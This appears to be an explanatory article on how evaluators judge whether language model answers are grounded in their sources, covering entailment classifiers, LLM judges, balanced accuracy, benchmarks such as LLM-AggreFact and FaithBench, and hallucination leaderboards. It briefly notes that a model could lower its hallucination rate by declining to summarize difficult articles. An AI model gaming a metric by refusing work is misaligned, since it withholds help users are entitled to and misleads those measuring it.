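# How evaluators score whether language model answers are grounded in their sources, and what each design discards

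## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded in its sources?

An answer from a large language model (LLM) is grounded to the extent that its source supports it. The source is the document, retrieved passage or tool output that the answer should be based on. LLMs, the programs behind ChatGPT and the AI answers at the top of Google's search page, write by predicting likely next words, and they can produce a fluent sentence about a drug trial that no evidence supports. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model to answer from. The source can also be a report that the user asks the model to summarize, or the output of a database that an AI agent queries.

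A model given the right document can still make claims that the document doesn't support. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for models that summarize supplied texts. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) note in *GauntletScore* that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of unsupported content between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, did better than all four, at 5.6 percent. Vectara's own automatic checker produces these rates, so they include its mistakes. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers in its search results, reach more than two billion people. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke 7,491 of them into 98,020 separate claims and found no adequate support in the cited pages for 11.0 percent of the claims.

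### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a new blood pressure drug, and the search step returns two documents. These invented documents will serve as the example throughout.

Source A describes a clinical trial in 240 adults, half on the drug and half on a placebo (a dummy pill). Blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg on the drug and by 3 mmHg on the placebo. Two people on the drug stopped taking it because of dizziness.

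Source B is a press release from the drug's maker, according to which the drug works within two weeks.

The assistant's answer contains five claims:

1. The trial enrolled 240 adults.
2. The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg.
3. The drug works within two weeks.
4. Nobody stopped taking the drug.
5. High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness, which many authors call groundedness, is an answer's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is right. Factuality is its agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. Claim 5 is factual but not faithful, because it is true but neither document mentions strokes. If the drug actually took six weeks to work, Claim 3 would be false but still faithful to the press release.

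Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real instance of a true addition. A news article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. One model's summary put the election in 2016, which was correct. (The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and moved him to the Labour party.)

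Researchers disagree about whether an answer is at fault when it adds true information that its sources do not contain. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve a summary. In their own data, however, annotators judged over 90 percent of the material that models had added from outside the article to be wrong. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual!* that much of what summarizers add is true and can supply useful background. The case against additions is stronger for search answers than for summaries, because a search answer comes with links so that the user can check it, and the user cannot check a statement against linked pages that do not contain it.

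A test by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, shows that factuality can improve while faithfulness declines. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi put about 4,000 difficult factual questions to Google and checked the AI Overviews, first in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent. But the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

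Google replied that the study has "serious holes" and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. The method is also harsh. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but checked support for every claim in the overview, so one unsupported detail could cause a correct answer to be marked as ungrounded. Oumi also compared claims with the text fragments that Google's links point to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages. Oumi found support for 67 percent of claims, and Xu and colleagues found support for 89 percent. The two teams also used different questions and checking models, but the amount of source text probably explains a good part of the gap.

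All these failures are often called "hallucination", which blurs the distinction. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the term widened from text with no basis in the input to almost any fluent falsehood. Claim 5 is a hallucination only in the older sense.

### Claims and the three relations

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself, and a sentence often contains several. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, gives the example of a sentence in which some airlines call weather and labor problems uncontrollable and experts dispute this. The sentence contains four claims, because the airlines and the experts each take a position on weather and on labor. In the source interview, the expert agrees that weather is uncontrollable and disputes only the point about labor. The interview therefore supports three of the claims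 but not the claim that experts dispute the point about weather. A checker must combine remarks from two speakers to find this out.

The test for each claim is entailment. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepted the text would, by ordinary reasoning, have to accept the statement as well. The wording need not match, and paraphrases and plain inferences count. Three relations between a source and a claim follow:

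- **Supported**: the source entails the claim.
- **Contradicted**: the source entails that the claim is false.
- **Absent**: the source entails neither.

Xu and colleagues found supported, contradicted and absent claims in live search answers. The claim that Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* matched a cited page almost word for word. One overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said Coachella tickets were available on the site AXS, which no cited page mentioned. Outright contradictions made up 2.7 percent of all claims, and claims absent from the cited pages made up 7.0 percent. The second figure is an upper estimate because the researchers could not read social media pages or paywalled text, which may contain some of the missing support.

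It is not always clear whether a claim is supported by its sources or absent from them. One overview gave an end time of about 10:30 p.m. for the 2026 Oscars. No cited page gave an end time for that year, but one gave 10:30 for the year before and another gave the usual length as three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues counted such loosely backed claims, 4.4 percent of the total, as supported, though a stricter reader would not.

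With more than one source, a claim has a relation to each of them. In the worked example they come out as follows.

| Claim | Source A (trial report) | Source B (press release) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 adults | supported | absent |
| 2. Lowered by 8 mmHg | supported | absent |
| 3. Within two weeks | absent | supported |
| 4. Nobody stopped | contradicted | absent |
| 5. Stroke risk | absent | absent |

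A claim can match its source and still mislead by what it leaves out, as claim 2 does. Its figure is in the trial report, so it counts as supported. But pressure also fell by 3 mmHg in people who took a dummy pill, so the drug itself accounts for only about 5 mmHg of the drop.

Many datasets and evaluators use one label, "unsupported", for both claims that the source contradicts and claims that are absent from it. *MiniCheck* does so on the grounds that contradictions are rare in its test data. They were more common in the AI Overviews, making up about a quarter of the claims that failed.

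The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not match these relations one to one. Maynez and colleagues (2020) call an error intrinsic if it garbles material from the source and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead defines intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source. One summary in the 2020 study called Goldsmith a "former" candidate. Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic, but by their account the article merely fails to confirm the claim, so it would not count as intrinsic under the 2026 definition.

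### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where a claim's support comes from, which is a separate question from whether the claim has support. It includes the passage a reader should check, such as a sentence or table cell, the document that contains the passage, and the kind of source. The kind of source matters because a trial report deserves more trust than a seller's press release. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) applies the same distinction between kinds of source to AI agents that investigate computer failures. Their reports mix readings from monitoring tools ("CPU utilisation on node X exceeded 95%") with the model's guesses about causes, and an engineer reading the finished text cannot tell which is which.

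A source's credibility is separate from whether it supports a claim, since a model can misreport a reliable source or accurately repeat an unreliable one. Xu and colleagues rated cited websites on a published credibility scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407, and found that the rating had little to do with whether the claims matched the pages.

The last part of provenance is whether two sources share an origin. Imagine that the search step had also returned a newspaper article which repeated the press release. Claim 3 would then have two documents behind it, but still only the maker's word. Hobbs and Hinson designed their checker to count evidence with a common origin once. (Some authors use the word differently: for Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, provenance is how the makers of a benchmark obtained its test data.)

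### Evaluators and how to score them

Developers can't compare millions of answers with their sources by hand, so they use evaluators, which are automatic systems that score faithfulness. Most evaluators use one of three designs. A classifier is a model trained to take a source and a claim and return a label or a probability of support, without writing any text. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate another model's answer, often by the fraction of its claims that the source supports. A correction loop checks an answer, has a model rewrite the parts that fail, and repeats. Kamelhar, who proposes an alternative, objects that all three treat supporting evidence as interchangeable, so claim 1, from the trial report, gets the same credit as claim 3, from the press release.

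Evaluators make mistakes too, and researchers measure these against human labels. The obvious measure is the share of claims on which the evaluator and humans agree, but it is misleading when most claims are supported. For example, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) assembled AggreFact-CNN, a set of machine-written news summaries, in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. As part of LLM-AggreFact, a larger public benchmark, it has 501 supported and 57 unsupported items. An evaluator that marked every item as supported would be right on 501 of 558, or 90 percent, while missing every error.

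Researchers therefore compute two rates and average them:

- keep rate = supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims
- catch rate = unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims
- balanced accuracy = (keep rate + catch rate) ÷ 2

Papers usually call the keep rate and the catch rate the true-positive and true-negative rates. An evaluator that passes every answer has a keep rate of 100 percent and a catch rate of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin would give.

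Hobbs and Hinson's results show how much the choice of measure matters. On AggreFact-CNN, they ran their own system, GauntletScore, and also ran Reader A, one of the commercial models inside it, by itself. Reader A passed 488 of the supported summaries and caught 21 of the unsupported ones, while GauntletScore passed 476 and caught 33. Both were right on 509 summaries, so accuracy alone would not show this difference.

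| Evaluator, on AggreFact-CNN | Keep rate | Catch rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 100% | 0% | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Reader A alone | 97.4% | 36.8% | 91.2% | 67.1% |
| GauntletScore | 95.0% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The two systems are level on plain accuracy, and barely above the one that reads nothing, but they are more than nine points apart on balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore. The test set is also small, with only 57 unsupported items, so catching or missing one changes balanced accuracy by nearly a point. Their 95 percent interval for GauntletScore runs from 69.8 to 83.0.

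Evaluators that make very different errors can also have nearly the same balanced accuracy. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia with their cited pages, GauntletScore reached 81.9 percent and Reader B, another of its component models, reached 81.7. GauntletScore accepted 71 percent of the supported claims and flagged 93 percent of the unsupported ones, while Reader B accepted 87 percent and flagged 77 percent. An editor using GauntletScore would see almost every error but would also have to review false alarms on nearly three in ten supported claims, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms teach people to ignore the checker. Reader B would let through almost a quarter of the unsupported claims.

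## How does a classifier decide whether a source supports a claim?

Most classifiers that check claims against sources developed from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one passage entails another. NLI models were trained mainly on pairs of single sentences, but an answer can run to several paragraphs and its source to many pages, so developers added steps before and after the model.

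### The procedure

A typical classifier checks an answer in six steps:

1. Split the source into chunks, which can be single sentences or passages of a few hundred words. The models behind the early classifiers could read only about 400 words at once.
2. Split the answer into sentences or claims.
3. For every pair of a chunk and a claim, compute the probability that the chunk entails the claim. The model produces a raw score for each label, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. With raw scores *a* for "supported" and *b* for "unsupported", the probability of support is e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*).
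4. For each claim, keep the highest probability over all the chunks.
5. Average these values over the claims.
6. Pass the answer if the average reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

With *m* chunks s₁ to sₘ, *n* claims c₁ to cₙ, and p(sᵢ, cⱼ) for the probability from step 3, the score of the answer is

Q = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ p(sᵢ, cⱼ)

and the answer passes if Q is at least the threshold. Systems vary the last two steps. Some take the lowest claim instead of the average, and others apply the threshold to each claim and report a label for each.

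The blood pressure answer illustrates the calculation, using invented probabilities. Each of the two documents is short enough to be one chunk.

| Claim | Source A (trial report) | Source B (press release) | Highest | Label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 adults | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | supported |
| 2. Lowered by 8 mmHg | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | supported |
| 3. Within two weeks | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 | supported |
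| 4. Nobody stopped | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | unsupported |
| 5. Stroke risk | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | unsupported |

Taking the highest value discards the information about which chunk supported the claim. Claims 1 and 3 come out of step 4 as 0.98 and 0.93, with no record that one rests on a trial and the other on a press release. The program can identify the highest-scoring chunk when it picks the maximum, so storing that information would take almost no extra work.

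Averaging the claim scores discards which claims failed. The average here is 0.60, so the answer passes even though two of its five claims are unsupported. A system that used the lowest claim score would score the answer 0.04 and reject it.

Applying the threshold then discards the probability, so a claim at 0.51 gets the same label as one at 0.98. Claims 4 and 5 also share a label, although the trial report contradicts claim 4 and neither document mentions claim 5.

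Another weakness of step 4 is that it requires a single chunk to contain all the support for a claim. Suppose the answer had said that the drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the placebo. If the 8 mmHg and 3 mmHg figures were in different chunks, neither chunk would entail the claim, and the classifier would reject a correct statement.

A long source also gives an unsupported claim more chances to pass. If each chunk had a 2 percent chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a claim checked against 20 chunks would pass by mistake 33 percent of the time. Newer classifiers can read a whole document at once, which avoids both problems, but long sources remain harder for them. Reader A, the commercial model that Hobbs and Hinson ran by itself, had a balanced accuracy of 80.2 percent on sources under 200 words and 74.7 percent on sources of 800 words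 or more. (The two groups draw on somewhat different datasets, so length may not account for the whole drop.)

### From FactCC to MiniCheck

The main obstacle for early developers was a lack of training data, because human labels for real model errors were scarce and expensive. To build FactCC in 2020, Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues instead took sentences from news articles, corrupted them by rules such as swapping a name or number or adding a "not", and trained a classifier to tell the corrupted sentences from faithful ones. Errors made by rule are cruder than the ones language models make.

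SummaC, from 2022, returned to ordinary NLI models but changed their input. It compared each sentence of the document with each sentence of the summary and combined the results, which its simplest version did with the maximum and the average in the formula above. AlignScore, from 2023, used longer chunks and a model trained on several related tasks, such as recognizing paraphrases, in addition to entailment.

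MiniCheck (2024) returned to artificial data but used GPT-4 to write it. In one of its two methods, GPT-4 breaks a claim into separate facts and writes a document in which each fact follows only from two sentences taken together. Deleting one of those sentences leaves a document that looks much the same but no longer supports the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to combine sentences because matching words isn't enough. The resulting small models matched GPT-4 at checking claims.

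A checker runs once for every sentence or claim, so checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the 2024 post that introduced LLM-AggreFact's public ranking of checkers. Running the whole benchmark cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on the tester's own hardware.

Two classifiers from this period are still often used for comparison. Bespoke Labs, a start-up, built Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its training set was small, with 35,000 examples according to IntuitionLabs, of which 21,000 came from ANLI, an existing collection of difficult entailment problems, and 14,000 were synthetic. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger open model, wrote the synthetic examples. When the public ranking opened in 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B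 ranked first, ahead of far bigger models.

The other is Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters, and Vectara uses a stronger commercial version to produce its leaderboard. The company keeps most details of the training confidential.

### Decision models

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which are general classifiers. A developer sends a decision model some text (the state) and a question with a fixed set of permitted answers (a typed question). The model returns one answer, along with a probability for each permitted answer. The start-up TypeSafe AI opened early access to the first well-known decision model, Jev, on 15 September. Witteveen (2026), in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*, describes the waste Jev is meant to remove, in which companies pay a language model to write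 text and then convert the text back into a label. Jev typically answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million tokens (word pieces) of input.

To check a claim with a decision model, the developer puts the claim and the evidence into the state and allows the answers "supported" and "not supported". The developer also writes the standard for support into the request, whereas an older classifier learned it from training examples. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) told Jev to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong in a number or date.

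One test compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model from OpenAI, on 495 human-labeled claims. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3 percent and Astra's was 73.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. But Jev passed 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1 percent, a difference that matters more than their similar balanced accuracy to a company that uses the checker to stop false statements from reaching customers.

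Do Rosario and Atef also tested whether the probability that a threshold discards is useful. They accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was far from 0.5 and sent the remaining claims to Astra. This reached 74.1 percent at $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of Astra's price. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well. On this sample, Jev's confidence was no help in finding the claims it was likely to get wrong.

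Hobbs and Hinson report a more encouraging result from a much larger set of claims. Their system, GauntletScore, includes two decision models, Readers A and B. Both were highly confident that a claim was supported in 5,911 cases, and the verdict was right in 98.7 percent of them. Human annotators had marked 78 percent of all the claims in the test as supported, so calling every claim supported would already have been right 78 percent of the time. The result also depends on two models agreeing. Still, it suggests that high confidence carries some information that a label alone loses.

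How Jev works internally is largely unknown. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that TypeSafe had published neither the model's weights nor a model card, the usual summary of how a model was made and tested. TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, which limits the claims it can check. For example, verifying that a drug beat the placebo by 5 mmHg requires subtraction, even when the model is given both figures.

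### How accurate are they?

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared classifiers with LLM judges on four sets of human-labeled summaries. They ran the classifiers on whole summaries and, separately, on individual claims that another model had extracted from them. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four sets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the best LLM judge, and its figures are for the best prompt in each column.

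| Evaluator | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | undisclosed | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Since guessing gives 50 percent, HHEM-2.1-Open was closer to guessing than to a perfect score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM because one of the four sets, FaithBench, consists of summaries of articles on which evaluators, including HHEM, had often disagreed. Without FaithBench, HHEM's average on whole summaries rises to 70.1 percent, but Bespoke-MiniCheck's also rises to 79.4 and GPT-4o's to 82.4, so the order stays the same. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, which makes HHEM, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

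Splitting summaries into claims helped the three smallest models, two of them by more than six points, but the two larger models did better on whole summaries. Small models probably have difficulty tracking several statements at once. Large models can track them, and may lose more from splitting because a claim can be unclear without the paragraph around it.

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact, the largest public comparison of these systems, which combines 11 existing datasets. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim. The test set has 29,320 claims.

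| Dataset | What the claims come from | What they are checked against | Test claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | answers, summaries and business descriptions by LLMs | retrieved passages, articles, structured data | 16,371 | 92% |
| ExpertQA | LLM answers to experts' questions | cited or retrieved evidence | 3,702 | 80% |
| LFQA | paragraph-length answers | retrieved web documents | 1,911 | 59% |
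| REVEAL | single steps of LLM reasoning | Wikipedia passages | 1,710 | 23% |
| FactCheck-GPT | LLM answers | web evidence | 1,566 | 24% |
| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | cited web pages | 1,088 | 73% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | summaries of council meetings | transcripts | 772 | 81% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | summaries of broadcast interviews | transcripts | 726 | 76% |
| AggreFact-CNN | multi-sentence news summaries | full articles | 558 | 90% |
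| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | full articles | 558 | 51% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements | cited web pages | 358 | 31% |

The ranking averages each system's balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, giving each dataset equal weight. RAGTruth supplies more than half of the claims but counts for only one eleventh of the score, the same as WiCE with its 358 claims. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, Jev scored 73.3 percent by this method and 79.3 percent when they pooled all the claims. Each system must also use a single threshold for all 11 datasets. Tuning the threshold for each dataset would help a little, and LLM-AggreFact recommends doing so when deploying a checker.

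By November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson copied the standings on 9 November and rechecked them on 15 November.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
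| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe AI | undisclosed | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | undisclosed | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 60.1 |

The order of the top five means little, because only one point separates first from fifth. AggreFact-CNN has so few unsupported summaries that each one a model detects adds 0.08 points to its overall average. If Clef had detected six more, it would have overtaken nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore, at 79.5 in its makers' own test, is level with the leader. The labels have also been public for years, and any of these models may have been trained on them.

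Jev scores 78.7 here, more than five points above what Do Rosario and Atef measured. They used a smaller sample from a different part of the benchmark and wrote their own instructions. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the gap, because a decision model takes its standard of support from the request.

A checker can average near 79 percent and still be lenient. Reader A, which scored 77.9 on the same test, accepted 89 percent of the supported claims but caught only 67 percent of the unsupported ones. Reader B's results were almost identical.

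The leading models have trouble with AggreFact-CNN because its summaries are several sentences long and mostly right, with one wrong detail. A model that judges such a summary as a whole tends to pass it, as the average did in the blood pressure example. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 of these summaries that GauntletScore judged correctly and Reader A did not. In eight of them, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

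ExpertQA is the hardest of the 11 datasets for all six models, which score between 59.0 and 60.6 percent on it. Reader A accepted 70 percent of ExpertQA's supported claims and rejected 51 percent of the unsupported ones. It was often wrong in both directions, so leniency doesn't explain the low score, and moving the threshold would mostly trade one kind of error for the other. A bigger model doesn't help either. On LFQA, nimble-v4-max scores more than six points higher than the smaller nimble-v4, but on ExpertQA the two differ by only 0.3 points. Reader C, the general-purpose frontier model inside GauntletScore, scored 60.3 percent on a sample of 272 ExpertQA claims.

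When such different systems all plateau at the same score, the most likely cause is the data. Specialists in fields such as medicine and law wrote ExpertQA's questions and judged the answers. A cardiologist may accept that a passage supports a claim because the missing link is common knowledge among cardiologists, while a classifier that relies only on the text will reject the claim. Some labels may also be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation by having new experts relabel a sample. Until someone does, a score of 60 on ExpertQA is weak evidence that a classifier can't handle specialist text.

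### From labels to a hallucination rate

Each model on Vectara's leaderboard summarizes the same private collection of articles. The model is told to use only the given passage and to keep the summary below a fifth of the passage's length. HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model summarized

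Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count toward its hallucination rate, so a model could lower that rate by refusing the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles the model summarized, and it limited its chart of the 25 best models to those with an answer rate of at least 95 percent.

The original collection had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues. By 2025 the best models had similar scores. Late that year Vectara replaced the collection with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens each, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are technically dense, such as a page from a processor's reference manual.

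Rates rose sharply, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, had rates above 10 percent. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, while its small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3 percent.

Newer models have not clearly improved. Hobbs and Hinson point out that in the table of 22 October 2026, where the figures range from 6.5 to 19.2 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

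These rates are the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, so they tend to be higher for models that write longer summaries. Suppose one claim in a hundred is unsupported and the checker never errs. A model that makes five claims per summary would have a hallucination rate of 4.9 percent, and one that makes 20 would have a rate of 18.2 percent, although their individual claims are equally reliable. Vectara lists each model's average summary length next to its rate but does not adjust the rate for it. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 11 percent that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews, because that figure is a share of claims.

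## What does a supported-or-not label leave out?

A two-label classifier sorts the five claims in the blood pressure answer into two groups, but an editor correcting the answer would have to handle nearly every claim differently.

| Claim | Label | What the documents contain | Sensible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 adults | supported | the trial report gives this number | none |
| 2. Lowered by 8 mmHg | supported | the trial report also gives 3 mmHg for the placebo | add the placebo figure |
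| 3. Within two weeks | supported | only the maker's press release backs it | attribute it to the maker |
| 4. Nobody stopped | unsupported | the trial report contradicts it | write that two people stopped |
| 5. Stroke risk | unsupported | neither document mentions strokes | find a source or delete it |

A program could correct claim 4 using the trial report it already has, but neither document contains anything it could use to repair claim 5. Claim 5 happens to be true, but "the drug raises the risk of stroke" would get the same label, and neither document provides a basis for distinguishing the two claims.

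### Why absence is weaker evidence than contradiction

Li and Song (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*. They write about knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, but the argument applies to any incomplete source. Suppose two worlds differ only in whether a certain claim is true, and the retrieved evidence doesn't cover the claim, so it is identical in both. A rule that uses only the evidence must then give the same verdict in both worlds. Rejecting the claim discards a truth in one world, and accepting it lets through a falsehood in the other. Even a more accurate classifier can't avoid this without more evidence or knowledge from outside the source.

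One of their examples is the question of when the baseball team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. The answer depends on two links, from the mascot to the San Francisco Giants and from the Giants to their 2014 title. If the search step misses the second link, the evidence does not contain the right answer.

Li and Song therefore propose a larger penalty for claims the sources contradict than for claims the sources don't mention. Their system multiplies the probability the language model gives each candidate answer by e^(−λE), where E is the penalty and λ sets how much the evidence counts, then rescales the results to sum to one. With λ = 1 and invented penalties of 1 for an absent claim and 4 for a contradicted one, an answer keeps 37 percent of its original probability before rescaling if its claim is absent and 2 percent if it is contradicted. A rule that rejects everything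 unsupported is equivalent to an infinite penalty in both cases. The proposal is purely theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

The penalty for a claim that the source doesn't mention should also depend on how complete the source is. If a name is missing from a full passenger list, the person probably wasn't on board, but if a press release doesn't mention strokes, a reader can't infer anything about strokes from the omission.

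How often claims absent from the source are true depends on the task. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues (2020) studied, annotators judged most additions to be wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) found many true additions in answers to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator labeled 900 answers from three small models, marking an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false claim. By that standard, 401 answers were hallucinated and 499 were not. Automatic evaluators then labeled the same answers. The LLM judges among them used two sets of instructions. One set applied a faithfulness standard, and the other told the judge to distinguish absence from contradiction and to allow correct additions.

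| Evaluator | Standard | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | faithfulness | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | faithfulness | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | factual correctness | 26 | 260 |

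GPT-5.4 flagged 778 answers under the faithfulness instructions, but the annotator had found nothing false in almost half of them. Valjakka and colleagues confirmed that extra material in the answers was a large part of the cause. When they deleted it from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

These flags are mistakes only if the aim is factual correctness. The reference answers are also very short, so an answer can easily go beyond them. True claims that go beyond the source are probably rarer when the source is a whole document. But the table also shows that a label means little unless readers know the standard used to assign it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 received identical faithfulness instructions, yet one flagged more than four times as many correct answers as the other.

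### FaithBench's four labels

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) let human annotators use more than two labels. Their benchmark has 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard collection, each summarized by ten models. To find hard cases, they ran five evaluators, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, and looked for articles on which the evaluators disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then dropped articles that relied on European sports terms unfamiliar to the annotators or contained stray captions or advertisements. Because the benchmark was built from hard cases, its error rates don't describe ordinary summaries.

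Eleven annotators, at least two for each summary, marked every doubtful passage and gave it a label:

- Consistent: the article supports the text.
- Benign: the article doesn't support the text, but general knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that is not benign, either because it contradicts the article or because it adds something that is neither inferable nor factual.

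The remark about stroke would be Benign and the claim about dropouts Unwanted. The labels reflect both how an addition relates to the source and whether it is true. A claim that contradicts the source can also be true. In an example from Bao and colleagues, an article states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odorless would be true but unfaithful to the article.

Each summary's label was the worst that any annotator gave to any part of it. The table gives the percentage of summaries that count as hallucinated under each of three definitions, for four of the ten models.

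| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or Questionable | Unwanted, Questionable or Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third among the ten models when only Unwanted summaries count as hallucinated, but falls to seventh when Benign ones count too. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst fault annotators found was a benign addition. A leaderboard with a single "hallucinated" label would rank it well behind Llama-3.1-70B without showing that the two models had equal shares of Unwanted summaries.

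### Turning four labels into two

Tamber and colleagues used the same 750 summaries but gave each one the worst label that a majority of annotators supported. They labeled 203 summaries Consistent, 84 Benign, 67 Questionable and 396 Unwanted, so 151, or one in five, fell into the two middle categories. Balanced accuracy needs two classes, so Bao and colleagues merged Benign with Consistent and Questionable with Unwanted, while Tamber and colleagues excluded the Benign and Questionable summaries.

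The choice changes an evaluator's score considerably. Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge, an LLM judge that sees the human labels for nine summaries of an article before judging the tenth. Its verdicts were as follows.

| Human label | Judged consistent | Judged inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (203) | 176 | 27 |
| Benign (84) | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable (67) | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted (396) | 74 | 322 |

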